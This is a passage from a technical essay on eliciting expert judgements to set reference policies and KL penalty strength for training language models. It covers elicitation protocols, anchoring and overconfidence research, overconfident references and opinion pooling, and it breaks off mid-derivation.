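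Few studies compare protocols directly. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, asked three specialists in motor neurone disease ten questions with known answers, first separately and then as a group following SHELF. The table shows three scores for each, where higher is better for the first score and lower is better for the other two.

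| | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score | Squared error of median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 0.64 | 34.9 | 18.8 |
| Cooke's model | 0.50 | 36.3 | 14.7 |
| Equal weights | 0.51 | 37.3 | 26.6 |
| Expert 3 alone | 0.29 | 40.2 | 24.7 |
| Expert 2 alone | 0.19 | 45.9 | 26.9 |
| Expert 1 alone | 0.18 | 48.5 | 2,939.8 |

SHELF did best on two measures and Cooke's model on the other, but three experts and ten questions are too few to rank the methods. The squared errors also depend on the units, so one question with a large numerical answer can dominate the last column. All three combinations beat every individual on the first two measures, which is a more useful result and fits the larger body of evidence on groups. But combining people could not remove mistakes they shared. On two of the ten questions, all the experts and all the combinations guessed too high.

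O'Hagan concludes that nobody has yet run an experiment large enough to show which protocol is best, and so do Hanea and colleagues. A developer can therefore reasonably choose on practical grounds. SHELF needs a skilled facilitator and requires all the experts to be available at the same time. Cooke's model needs good calibration questions, and this requirement is a serious obstacle when experts are asked for a reference policy.

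### Judging consequences instead of parameters

A prior in statistics usually describes a model's parameters, which experts may not understand. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, call neural networks an extreme example, because they can have thousands of parameters with no interpretation. Modern language models have billions. In prior predictive elicitation, an expert instead judges observable outcomes, such as how many patients out of 100 will recover, and the analyst looks for a prior that would lead the model to predict those results.

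In symbols, a model with parameters θ and prior p(θ) predicts an observation y with probability

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

The expert makes judgements about the left-hand side, and the analyst has to work back to p(θ). Many priors may fit the same answers, so the analyst usually has to assume a family of distributions. Falconer and colleagues warn that the method takes longer than asking about parameters directly, and that analysts have to adapt it to each task.

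The same idea also works as a check on answers experts have already given. In the motor neurone study, an online program used each specialist's estimates to draw 100 imaginary patients, coloured by their results on two diagnostic tests. It also calculated a proportion that the specialist had not estimated directly. If the picture or the proportion looked wrong, the specialist could change the original estimates.

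Mikkola and colleagues recommend asking more questions than the analyst needs to determine a distribution. People's answers are imprecise, so a distribution that compromises between several of them will probably represent people's knowledge better than one that exactly fits the minimum number. Extra answers also reveal contradictions. If people find probabilities difficult, an analyst can show them hypothetical samples and ask which look likely.

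A reference policy is in one respect easier to elicit than an ordinary prior. It already assigns probabilities to observable text, so anyone can sample from it without solving an integral. But there are far too many possible texts to ask people about each one.

### Describing how a system should behave

People can judge how often a system should refuse, hedge, ask a question or take a side in a described case, but not how probable a particular 300-word answer should be. The rest of this section extends elicitation beyond the uses its developers intended, and the figures are invented.

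Suppose a user asks an assistant, "Should my country let in fewer immigrants?" with no other context. The facilitator asks a respondent what the assistant should do in 100 such conversations. Shares for four possible responses that must add up to 100 are awkward to judge together, so the facilitator asks about them in stages. The respondent thinks the assistant should decline to discuss the subject in 10 conversations, first ask what the user wants to know in a third of the remaining 90, and take a side in a sixth of the remaining 60.

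| Behaviour | Desired share | Share in candidate reference |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | 10% | 20% |
| Ask a question first | 30% | 14% |
| Set out both sides | 50% | 65% |
| Take a side | 10% | 1% |

The analyst fills in the last column by sampling many replies from the candidate and sorting them. Several respondents can answer privately and then discuss their differences, as in SHELF, which has a template for proportions that must add up to one.

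Someone who wants the assistant to ask a question first in 30% of conversations may want variety, so that users do not all get the same treatment. Or they may be thinking of details that the description left out, such as whether the user is a student writing an essay. In that case, the assistant's behavior should depend on those details rather than on chance. The facilitator can find out which they mean by asking whether 100 identical messages should get different replies. If the answer is no, the analyst should split the case into more specific ones.

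Respondents should also see samples, because a label such as "set out both sides" can cover both a fair summary and a slanted one. Like the 100 imaginary patients, 100 replies from the candidate would give a good impression of its common behaviours but reveal little about rare ones. If the candidate does something once in a thousand replies, a batch of 100 will contain no example of it about 90% of the time. The facilitator can also show unlabelled batches from two candidates and ask which is closer to what the respondent wants.

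Developers could study what people have done instead of asking them. *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2023) proposes inferring experts' beliefs from their past decisions. Its example uses 9,580 first parole hearings in New York, of which 2,618 ended in release. It treats a refusal as a sign that the board expected the prisoner to reoffend. This avoids hypothetical questions, but a refusal also reflects how bad the board thinks reoffending would be. A cautious board might refuse parole even when the risk is quite small.

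That confusion matters less when the aim is to copy decisions rather than to recover beliefs. From records of nurses' calls, a developer could learn how often experienced nurses ask a question before giving advice, but not how often the nurses think they should have asked one.

### A worked example for the KL strength

Hardly anyone has an opinion about β itself. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) explains that statisticians can express the strength of some priors as an effective sample size, the number of observations the prior is worth. That does not work for β, because no number of comparisons will outweigh the reference. A developer can instead ask people about the size of a majority.

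Rearranging the earlier formula for the majority needed to bring two responses to equal probability gives

β = ln(p / (1 − p)) / ln k

where k is the reference policy's odds against a response, and p is the share of raters who must prefer it before the trained model makes it equally likely.

Suppose the current model sets out both sides nine times as often as it asks a question first. The facilitator asks: "If we knew exactly how many users preferred the question, how large a majority would it take before the model should do each equally often?" The respondent says 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1, so β = ln 3 / ln 9 = 0.5.

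One answer is enough to calculate β but not to check it, so the facilitator asks a second question, about a behaviour that the reference disfavours by 99 to 1. The respondent says 90%, which gives β = ln 9 / ln 99, or about 0.48. A respondent whose β was exactly 0.5 would have said 91%, so the two answers agree well.

These estimates of β are less precise than they look. If the respondent rounds to the nearest 5%, the first answer could mean anything from 72.5% to 77.5%, which puts β between 0.44 and 0.56. The second answer puts β between 0.42 and 0.55. Reporting β more precisely than "about a half" would be misleading.

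A respondent who struggles to name a majority can react to suggested figures instead. The facilitator proposes 60%, then 90%, and keeps adjusting the figure until the respondent can't decide. Falconer and colleagues describe similar methods for eliciting probabilities, in which an expert chooses between bets.

Further questions may show that no single β fits. Suppose the odds under the reference policy are a million to one against a third behaviour. At β = 0.5, that behaviour would need a majority of 99.9%. The respondent might say that 95% is enough, which implies a β of 0.21. Perhaps they think that, beyond a certain point, greater rarity doesn't call for more caution. The facilitator should show them the conflict and let them revise any answer. If they stand by all three, the standard KL penalty does not represent what they want.

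The stakes can cause a similar conflict. The same respondent might require a 95% majority before a medical helpline gives some unusual advice as often as the usual advice, even if the reference odds against it are only 9 to 1. That implies a β of 1.34. The developer could use a larger β for medical conversations, or keep β at 0.5 and train the reference until its odds against the advice are 361 to 1. Both would require the same majority, but the second option presents a judgement about harm as if it were a probability.

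The question is about kinds of behaviour because the odds between individual long texts depend heavily on phrasing. The formula applies exactly to a kind of behaviour only if every response of that kind has the same reward. Suppose refusals all earn 1, while half of the answers earn 0 and half earn 2. Both kinds average 1, but at β = 0.5 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of answering rather than refusing by about 3.8, because it strongly favours the answers that earn 2. The analyst should therefore calculate the result from the individual rewards, not their averages.

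The elicited value is also only a starting point for training. The facilitator asked about exactly known preferences, so the answer corresponds to β₀ in the earlier model, which the analyst still has to adjust for an unreliable reward. Training may also stop far from the optimum, as Chen and colleagues found, so after training with the calculated β, developers should measure how often the model shows each behaviour and let the respondent inspect new samples. If a 75% majority has barely changed the model's behaviour, the developers have not carried out the respondent's wishes, whatever β they used.

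### No outcome to score against

Hanea and colleagues limit structured protocols to questions whose answers someone could in principle check, and leave value judgements to other methods. Experts could therefore use such a protocol to estimate the rate of illness among the over-85s in 2035, but not to decide how often an assistant should take a side on immigration, because no later event will show that the right figure was 10%.

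Questions about desired behaviour have no true answers, and this removes much of what makes elicitation scientific. Cooke's model needs true answers for its calibration questions. Nor can anyone detect overconfidence. If a respondent says that the share should be between 5% and 15%, there is no true value that could fall outside the range and show it was too narrow.

SHELF's impartial observer is also harder to imagine when people disagree about values. When experts disagree about a fact, the observer can consider whose evidence is stronger. But two people may agree on every fact about immigration and chatbots and still want different things from an assistant. An observer who picks a figure between theirs is proposing a compromise, and someone should defend it as a compromise rather than as a better-supported answer.

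High scores on related factual questions would not justify using Cooke's model to give some respondents more weight on questions of value. The shuffling test suggests that people who do well on some factual questions tend to do well on others. But someone who is excellent at estimating how many callers have had a heart attack has no special authority on how many unnecessary hospital visits are acceptable to prevent one missed emergency.

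It is better to ask about facts and values separately where possible. For the helpline, the facilitator can first ask nurses what proportion of callers with certain symptoms turn out to have an emergency. Suppose they say 3%. The facilitator can check this answer against hospital records, so Cooke's scores make sense here. The facilitator can then ask respondents how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily. If they say 20 times, the helpline should send callers to hospital when the probability of an emergency exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%. At 3%, these callers should not go. If records later show that the true figure is 6%, the advice should change, but the facilitator does not have to ask about values again.

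Less of the immigration question can be checked. Respondents could predict how many users will think an answer is biased, and a survey could test the prediction. The survey would not determine how much weight the developer should give to users' impressions of bias.

For the rest, developers can at least check that people understood the questions and mean what they say. They can repeat a question a few weeks later in different words, or show respondents what a model with their chosen shares writes and ask whether they still approve of those shares. If the answers change, developers have good reason not to rely on precise figures. Stable answers would show that respondents have a settled view, though other people might reasonably reject it.

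### More prompts than anyone can judge

Elicitation works for a handful of quantities, but users may ask an assistant about thousands of subjects. Hanea and colleagues cite advice that experts can reasonably answer 20 questions in a day, although nobody seems to have measured how quality falls as the number rises. The table for the immigration case contains three independent figures, so at that rate a group could cover six or seven such cases in a day. The full SHELF procedure is slower, and the 2014 workshop produced three distributions.

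O'Hagan describes ways to estimate many quantities from a few judgements. The experts in 2014 considered three widely separated age groups, and the analysts fitted a curve to estimate the ages in between. Similarly, nurses at a helpline could judge a mild, a moderate and a severe case, and the analyst would estimate the rest. This works because severity is roughly a single scale. Political questions have no such order, so answers about immigration and taxation are little help in estimating what people want on abortion.

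The European Food Safety Authority recommends starting with a rough guess for every quantity, then varying each one to see how much it affects the result. Experts then give their full attention only to the quantities that affect it substantially. The formula for the target policy makes this easy to do for a reference policy. Suppose the analyst doesn't know whether a behaviour's share in the reference should be 5% or 10%. If the behaviour has a reward advantage of 1 over the alternatives and β is 0.1, its final share exceeds 99.9% either way. If the rewards are tied, its final share is the same as its share in the reference, 5% or 10%. Respondents should spend most of their time on cases where raters will be nearly indifferent, or where the raters' instructions don't mention the behaviour.

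Another option is to train respondents in person on a few cases, then send them a questionnaire about many more. The 2014 project did this for a set of alternative scenarios. Training in person reduces the risk that people will misunderstand written instructions, a problem that ruined the first Delphi attempt.

People who judge cases separately can also miss how the cases should relate to one another. One group might decide that an assistant should criticise a left-wing party's policy in 10% of conversations, and another group might choose 5% for a right-wing party. Both groups might object if they saw the two figures side by side. The facilitator should therefore ask whether certain cases need equal treatment. This may be easier to answer than any question about percentages, and the answer can also apply to parties that nobody discussed.

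### From a table to a model

A table of desired shares can't serve as a reference policy. Training needs a model that gives a probability to every token of every response. The simplest way to get one is to adjust the candidate by multiplying each response's probability by the ratio of the desired to the current share of its behaviour:

π_new(y) = π_ref(y) × desired share / current share

In the immigration example, every reply that takes a side becomes ten times as likely, and every refusal becomes half as likely. The resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the candidate of all policies with the desired shares, about 0.26 nats.

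A developer can approximate it by filtering samples. Out of 10,000 replies from the candidate, about 100 will take a side. The developer keeps all of these, plus a random 100 of the 2,000 refusals, 300 of the 1,400 questions and 500 of the 6,500 balanced answers. Fine-tuning on these 1,000 replies should move the model towards the proportions in the table. If the candidate had never taken a side, someone would have had to write those replies by hand, and that person's choices would have influenced the reference.

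A person or another model must decide which replies count as taking a side, and sorting errors will change the result. If the sorter wrongly places 1% of the balanced answers in the side-taking group, they will make up 65 of about 165 replies there, or about two-fifths of the examples meant to teach the model to take a side. Checking a random sample of replies from each group matters most for the rarest behaviours.

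Fine-tuning also affects prompts that respondents never considered. A model fine-tuned to take a side more often on immigration may also do so on religion, where the same people might have wanted it to stay neutral. To check for this, the developer can leave some of the described cases out of fine-tuning, ask respondents for shares on them, and compare those shares with the new model's behaviour before using it as the reference.

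Finally, the table doesn't specify which side the model should take. If 90 of the candidate's 100 side-taking replies support immigration, the new reference will keep roughly that nine-to-one balance while producing side-taking replies ten times as often. No respondent has approved that balance, so the facilitator needs to ask them about it before anyone trains the model.

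## Anchoring and overconfidence

If respondents learn that nine in ten of the candidate's replies that take a side on immigration favour it, they may ask for a balance closer to that than they otherwise would. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting value. Elicitation protocols also try to limit overconfidence, which means giving probabilities that are too extreme, or ranges that are too narrow, for one's accuracy.

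Overconfidence is a fairly good analogy for a reference policy that puts too much probability on a few responses, but anchoring is a misleading analogy for the KL penalty, which keeps a model near its starting point during preference training.

### Starting values

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment that used a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the number 10, and 45 among people who saw 65. The 55-point difference between two meaningless numbers moved the median by 20 points, or 36% of the difference. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

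People can also supply their own anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate a product. The correct answer was 40,320, but the median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and only 512 for the same numbers in ascending order, presumably because the first few steps in that order gave a smaller result.

Anchoring has held up better than many findings in psychology. In 1995, Jacowitz and Kahneman asked people for the length of the Mississippi. The median estimate was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 after a question about whether the river was longer or shorter than 70 miles, and 1,500 after the same question about 2,000 miles. FORRT's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of this study and no others. It was part of the project reported in *Investigating Variation in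 Replicability*, in which Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated consistently. The size of the effects depended little on whether people took part online or in a laboratory, or on whether they were American.

Anchoring also affects the probability judgements that elicitation relies on. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan describes an exercise from ten training courses. Participants judged the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in 2011, and the probability that there were more than 2 million. O'Hagan randomly assigned which question came first, with about 90 people answering in each order. On average, people who answered the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on both questions. This pattern appeared in every course, with a single exception on one question. The participants were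 not drawn from a defined population.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Someone is well calibrated if 90% of their 90% ranges contain the true value. Moore and Healy's *Trouble With Overconfidence* uses "overprecision" for excessive certainty about the accuracy of one's beliefs, to distinguish it from other things researchers call overconfidence. Tversky and Kahneman reported that in most studies, about 30% of true values fell outside people's 98% ranges, when only 2% should have.

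Knowing more about a subject reduces overconfidence surprisingly little. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals 40 questions, and had them answer each with a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. Half the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert in one subject and novice in the other. The table shows how often the ranges contained the true value.

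| Type of question | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 44% | 41% |
| Quantities | 43% | 36% |

On the percentage questions, the experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower. These differences almost cancelled out in how often the ranges contained the truth, so the experts gave more useful answers without being much better calibrated. Another 136 students, who predicted these results, expected the experts' ranges to contain the truth about 75% of the time.

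These experts knew the subject but did not regularly make such estimates. The same may be true of the advertising, oil and money management professionals in an earlier study that McKenzie and colleagues review. Those professionals' 90% and 95% ranges typically contained the true value 40% to 60% of the time. In two other studies, experts did tasks closer to their usual work. In one, experts and well-informed novices forecast exchange rates a day and a week ahead, and both groups' 90% ranges contained the true value only 40% to 56% of the time. In the other, auditors did much better. Their 98% ranges contained the true account balance 93% of the time, but the researchers had trained them in detail and let them revise their answers. The weak results fit the larger collection by Cooke and colleagues, in which most experts failed a test of statistical accuracy.

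Anchoring may cause some of this overconfidence. People asked for a range often start from their best estimate and may not move far enough from it in either direction. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with 24 quantities. One group named values that they thought had a 10% or 90% chance of exceeding the true value. A second group saw the first group's median answers and gave odds that each exceeded the true value. If the two groups had agreed, the second group's odds would have been 9 to 1, but their median was 3 to 1. Events that the first group had given a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. The second group was slightly too cautious, since events that it gave an average chance of 34% happened 26% of the time.

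People may also be overconfident because they don't treat "95%" as an exact instruction. O'Hagan asked course participants how long a taxi journey to Heathrow might take. Their first answers averaged about 90 minutes, whether he asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of.

People can give overconfident answers even when they know they are unsure. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes work by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people gave 90% ranges and then estimated that far fewer than 90% of them, perhaps half, would contain the truth. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, offer an explanation. They asked people for the probabilities of different commuting times for a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia, among other quantities. Because a respondent may be wrong about the average commute, a well-calibrated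 answer has to be more spread out than the real distribution. People's answers were only about as spread out as the real distribution. They knew they were unsure of the average, but did not know how to include that doubt in their probabilities.

### Are these really errors?

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist, has long argued that much of the evidence for cognitive biases comes from how researchers ask their questions. *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (Gigerenzer, 1991) reports two experiments in which people answered general knowledge questions, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and stated their confidence in each answer. After every 50 questions, they also estimated how many they had got right.

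| | 80 people | 97 people |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in single answers | 67% | 72% |
| People's estimate of their share correct | 52% | 52% |
| Actual share correct | 52–53% | 56% |

People looked overconfident when judging single answers but not when judging their overall score. Gigerenzer concludes that people distinguish these two judgments, as many statisticians do. On the frequentist view, probability applies only to long-run frequencies, so confidence in a single answer cannot violate the rules of probability.

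Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that researchers had told participants to match their confidence to their expected accuracy. A patient could reasonably complain about a surgeon who was right only 75% of the time when "99% confident" of a full recovery. They also pointed out that questions about frequency can produce errors in the opposite direction. In one study, psychology students answered 72% of questions correctly. Their average confidence in their answers was 81%, but they thought they had got only 63% right. Choosing questions at random from a subject removed overconfidence when the questions were easy, but not when they were harder.

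In a rejoinder, *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), Gigerenzer denied claiming that frequency questions remove every illusion, and said the real issue was the narrow standards researchers use to diagnose errors. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) extends the criticism to economists who portray biases as persistent and harmful.

Kynn brought the dispute to statistics in *The 'heuristics and biases' bias in expert elicitation* (2008), complaining that statisticians still treated the papers of the 1970s as definitive, although later work had largely refuted many of their claims. According to Manzi and Forster, Kynn recommends wording questions appropriately and breaking the task into parts. The staged questions about declining, asking and taking a side follow the second recommendation.

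Kynn is right that an analyst should not blame every odd answer on a fixed defect in human judgement, but the case against anchoring and overconfidence as biases is weaker. Anchoring is not among Gigerenzer's main examples, and it later replicated on a large scale. On overconfidence, both sides accept that the form of the question changes the answer. If someone's 90% range has only a 45% chance of containing the truth, a prior built from it will be poor, whether or not the person broke a rule of probability.

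### Countermeasures

Rewards have a poor record of reducing overconfidence. Tversky and Kahneman report that scoring rules that reward good calibration do not eliminate it, and Gigerenzer cites evidence that warnings and money have little or no effect. Haran's dissertation calls overprecision the hardest type of overconfidence to reduce.

Changing how the question is asked works better. *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study in which experts gave a realistic lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and only then said how confident they were in the range. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, a much smaller gap than in earlier studies, though differences in the experts or questions could explain part of the improvement. The method still makes sense, because people seem to be better at judging how reliable a range is than at producing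 a range with a given reliability.

Another method divides the possible values into bins and asks for the probability of each. Soll and colleagues cite evidence that this leads to better calibration than asking for a single range, although people in their own experiments were still overconfident when they used bins. But people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they see. When O'Hagan asked how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics, people gave "less than 60" an average probability of 7.7% when it was one category and a total of 10.4% when it was split into two. Some of the improvement from bins may therefore come from this bias offsetting overconfidence. The same bias could distort a table of desired behaviour, since splitting "take a side" into "support" and "oppose" may raise the total share that respondents give to taking a side.

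An analyst can also correct the answers afterwards. Falconer and colleagues describe a method for estimating an expert's typical errors from past answers and adjusting new answers to offset them. Like the weights in Cooke's model, it works only for questions of fact.

The most dependable way to deal with anchoring is to vary the starting value at random across respondents. This lets the analyst measure the size of the effect and prevents a single anchor from pushing everyone the same way, though it does not protect any individual respondent from anchoring.

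### Why the pull towards the reference is different

A large β, or a small difference in reward, keeps the target policy near the reference. This resembles a person adjusting too little from an anchor, but the differences matter in practice.

Anchoring is an error relative to what the person would have said without the irrelevant number. People do not choose how strongly it affects them, and they cannot remove it by trying harder. The pull towards the reference, by contrast, is part of the objective, so a developer sets its strength, can calculate its effect at the optimum, and can turn it off. Staying near a starting point is also right if the starting point contains good information. Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, which is unrelated to the United Nations, a reference trained on experienced nurses' calls contains information about good advice.

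The KL penalty pulls the policy toward the reference even if the reference is uninformative. If the developer chose the reference at random, the pull would be just as strong but unjustified. That would be a fault in the choice of reference, which the developer could correct by choosing another.

Anchoring in human judgements also needs a different remedy from the KL penalty's pull towards the reference policy. Suppose respondents would have wanted an assistant to take a side in 10% of conversations, but ask for 20% because they saw a high figure first. If their answer sets the reference policy and the rewards are equal whether or not the model takes a side, a model trained to the optimum will take a side 20% of the time at any positive β. If the anchored judgements are in the ratings instead, lowering β makes the model follow them more closely, which worsens the bias. A developer who thinks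 of the KL penalty as a kind of anchoring might lower β and wrongly believe that this had removed the human bias.

### Judging a baseline after seeing the model

Anchoring can bias people when they decide how often a system should do something after seeing how often the current model does it. Suppose one group learns that the model takes a side in 1% of conversations, and another learns that a different model does so in 30%. If the effect were as strong as in the United Nations experiment, the second group would ask for a share about 10 percentage points higher. The effect may not carry over at this size, but if it did, the difference would be as large as the 10% share in the earlier example.

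A difference between the groups could come from anchoring or from information in the samples. Samples can teach respondents what a behaviour looks like, and someone may reasonably change their mind after reading a fair answer that takes a side. To separate the two explanations, the analyst can show both groups the same replies, attach a percentage drawn at random, and tell everyone that it was random. If respondents' desired shares still follow the percentage, information cannot explain the difference.

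In ordinary use, the facilitator can first ask for private answers, then show equal numbers of examples of each behaviour, and finally reveal the model's current shares. Recording the answers at each stage would show whether the examples or the shares changed people's minds.

Questions about β need similar care. If the facilitator suggests possible majorities, the same person might settle on 70% when the suggestions start low and 80% when they start high. With reference odds of 9 to 1, these answers imply β = 0.39 and β = 0.63. The facilitator should therefore start low with half the respondents and high with the other half.

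Overconfidence can enter through the estimate of w, the share of the variation in measured reward that reflects true reward. A developer with β₀ = 0.5 who is sure that w is about 0.5 will set β to 1. If w is really 0.25, β should be 2. An interviewer could ask the developer for a range for w and then ask how often such ranges turn out to be right. This would at least show whether the developer has considered that w could be that low.

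### Inheriting β = 0.1

Many teams have used β = 0.1 for DPO since Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method, although Liu and colleagues got better scores at much lower values in their tests. Anchoring could explain why teams copy a number from an earlier paper, but so could several sensible reasons. A full search costs money, and using the same value makes results easier to compare. A team that distrusts its ratings may prefer not to weaken the penalty. Unlike a random number from a wheel, a value that worked in one project is also some evidence of what will work in the next.

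The parallel with statistics suggests that practical difficulty matters a good deal. Mikkola and colleagues observe that people who build Bayesian models often improvise their priors or take them from published recommendations. They attribute this mainly to a lack of general methods, convenient software and convincing success stories rather than to bias, though they acknowledge that this is partly their impression of the field.

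A published value of 0.1 isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, or even to show that a team copied it. The Jais 2 team, for example, chose 0.1 after a search. Evidence about how teams behave when their circumstances change would be more useful.

| Explanation | Behaviour that would support it |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Teams with the same test results choose different values when they start from different, randomly assigned defaults |
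| Cost | Teams move away from 0.1 once extra training runs become cheap or automatic |
| Convention | Teams keep 0.1 in published comparisons but tune β for their own products |
| Caution | Teams keep or raise 0.1 when ratings are unreliable or errors are serious, and lower it elsewhere |

More than one of these could be true of the same team. The experiment in the first row would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could give all the developers the same results from a search over β, draw a "default" at random in front of them, and ask which value they would use. The results should include some close scores, such as Mistral's 16.06 at β = 0.02 and 16.25 at β = 0.01. If one setting were far better than the rest, almost everyone would choose it, and the experiment could not detect anchoring.

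### References that are too sure

A reference policy is overconfident if it concentrates probability more sharply than the behaviour it is meant to predict. If it is meant to predict what trusted people do, developers can check this. For example, among held-out calls where the reference gives a 90% probability to sending the caller to hospital, the nurses should have sent the caller there about 90% of the time.

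Suppose the reference policy should favor one response over another by 9 to 1, but squaring its probabilities has made the odds 81 to 1. At β = 0.5, the target policy now makes the two responses equally likely only if 90% of raters prefer the less favored one, up from 75%, just as if β had doubled. Halving β restores the 75% threshold. But where raters have no preference between two responses, odds that should be 2 to 1 are still 4 to 1, whatever the value of β.

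Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found a more dramatic failure in simulated robots. They trained a reference on expert demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to improve on it. The actions were continuous quantities, and both policies were normal distributions. With means μ and μ_ref and standard deviations σ and σ_ref, the divergence is

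KL = ln(σ_ref / σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ_ref)²] / (2σ_ref²) − ½

The variance σ_ref² is in the denominator, so the penalty for a given difference in means grows without limit as the reference becomes more certain. The reference's contribution to the gradient, for an action a, has size

β |a − μ_ref| / σ_ref²

At β = 1, an action 0.5 away from the reference's mean contributes 50 if the variance is 0.01, and 500 if it is 0.001.

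Rudner and colleagues tested this by fixing the reference's average action, which achieved 60% of the best possible performance, and setting its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the divergence and the gradients grew very large, training became unstable, and learning slowed or failed. They also tried smaller variances, but these produced numbers too large for the computer to handle.

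Ordinary training can produce overconfident reference policies. The neural networks usually used as references became more certain, rather than less, in situations far from any demonstration. The KL penalty then forced the policy to copy their poor predictions. Combining several networks did not fully prevent this. Rudner and colleagues solved the problem with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. On a task in which a robotic hand opens a door, they gave every reference the same average actions and changed only the variances. The success rate was nearly 100% with the Gaussian process's variances and at most 20% with the neural networks' variances.

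Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem. The neural-network references already had a floor of about 0.01, but their variance was still no higher in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones. A reference needs more variance specifically in unfamiliar situations. Raising it everywhere would also risk giving some probability to things the trusted people would never do.

The numbers do not transfer directly to language models, which choose from a list of tokens. For these models, the reward needed to offset a low reference probability grows only slowly as that probability falls.

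The wider lesson probably does apply here. A helpline's reference policy may be well calibrated on the kinds of call in its training data but far too confident on others. Developers can check for this by leaving a whole category of calls, such as those about children, out of fine-tuning and then comparing the policy's probabilities on those calls with what the nurses did.

### Language models in place of experts

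A developer could ask a language model, instead of a panel, for a prior or a table of shares, which would be cheap enough to do for thousands of prompts. Developers cannot tell from evidence about human judgement how well a model would do, but they can give it the same tests.

Anchoring is easier to measure in a model than in a person. People remember the first number they saw, so researchers have to compare different groups. A developer can ask the same model the same question in a thousand fresh conversations, each with a different irrelevant number in the prompt, and measure how far the answers shift toward that number. Another simple test would be to reverse the order of the questions, as O'Hagan did.

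Testing calibration needs more care, because the model may have read the answers. A model that gives excellent ranges for city populations might be recalling a table, so its success is weak evidence that its ranges for an unfamiliar quantity will be good. Unpublished records are a better test. For various symptoms, the developer could ask the model for a 90% range for the proportion of callers who had an emergency, then compare the ranges with hospital data that the model has never seen.

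Asking one model the same question repeatedly adds little information if its errors are highly correlated. If 20 answers have errors with a correlation of 0.8, their average is about as reliable as the average of 1.2 independent answers. Treating them as 20 independent experts would make the resulting prior much too narrow. Different models may also share training data, so the developer should measure how correlated their errors are before counting them as separate experts.

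These tests apply only to questions of fact. If a developer asks a model how often an assistant should take a side on immigration, the model's answer will reflect its training, including any preferences it learned from earlier raters and developers. Using that answer to build the next reference policy would pass those preferences on, even if nobody had examined them.

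## Combining references from people who disagree

People can still want different things after bias is removed from their answers. Suppose two groups each supply a reference policy for how an assistant should respond when a user asks whether to let in fewer immigrants. The first group wants the assistant to support immigration in 80% of conversations, set out both sides in 19% and oppose immigration in 1%. The second group wants the reverse. Training needs one reference policy, so the developer has to combine the two.

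### Linear and logarithmic pools

An opinion pool is a formula that turns several people's probability distributions into one. Give each group i a share s_i, with the shares adding up to one. The linear pool is the weighted average:

π_lin(y) = s₁ π₁(y) + s₂ π₂(y) + …

The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which amounts to multiplying powers of them and rescaling:

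π_log(y) = π₁(y)^s₁ × π₂(y)^s₂ × … / N

Here N is the number that makes the result add up to one. With equal shares, the two groups' references combine as follows.

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.405 | 0.24 |
| Both sides | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Oppose | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.405 | 0.24 |

The linear pool keeps both groups' answers and gives the compromise no more probability than each group gave it. The logarithmic pool makes the compromise the most common answer, although each group wanted it in less than a fifth of conversations.

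The two pools differ most when one group gives an answer zero probability. Any positive power of zero is zero, so under the logarithmic pool a group with a 1% share can veto an answer that everyone else wants. Under the linear pool, that group can lower the answer's probability by only about 1%. More generally, the linear pool never gives an answer less than s_i times its probability under group i's reference. With two equal groups, an answer therefore needs at most 0.69β more reward than it would under its own group's reference. The logarithmic pool puts no limit on this extra reward, so it can lose coverage that one of the groups supplied.

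The logarithmic pool can also give a result that differs from both groups' preferences on a point where they agree. Both groups want the assistant to take a side in 81% of conversations. The linear pool preserves that figure, but the logarithmic pool lowers it to 48%. If the developer had merged "support" and "oppose" into one category before pooling, both formulas would have given 81%. The result of logarithmic pooling therefore depends on how finely the developer divides the answers.

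### Adding up the penalties

A developer might never choose a pool explicitly, and simply subtract a KL penalty for each reference, weighted by the groups' shares. For a single prompt, the total is

Σ_i s_i KL(π, π_i) = Σ_y π(y) [log π(y) − Σ_i s_i log π_i(y)]

The shares add up to one, which is why log π(y) appears only once. The weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product in the logarithmic pool, or log [N π_log(y)]. So

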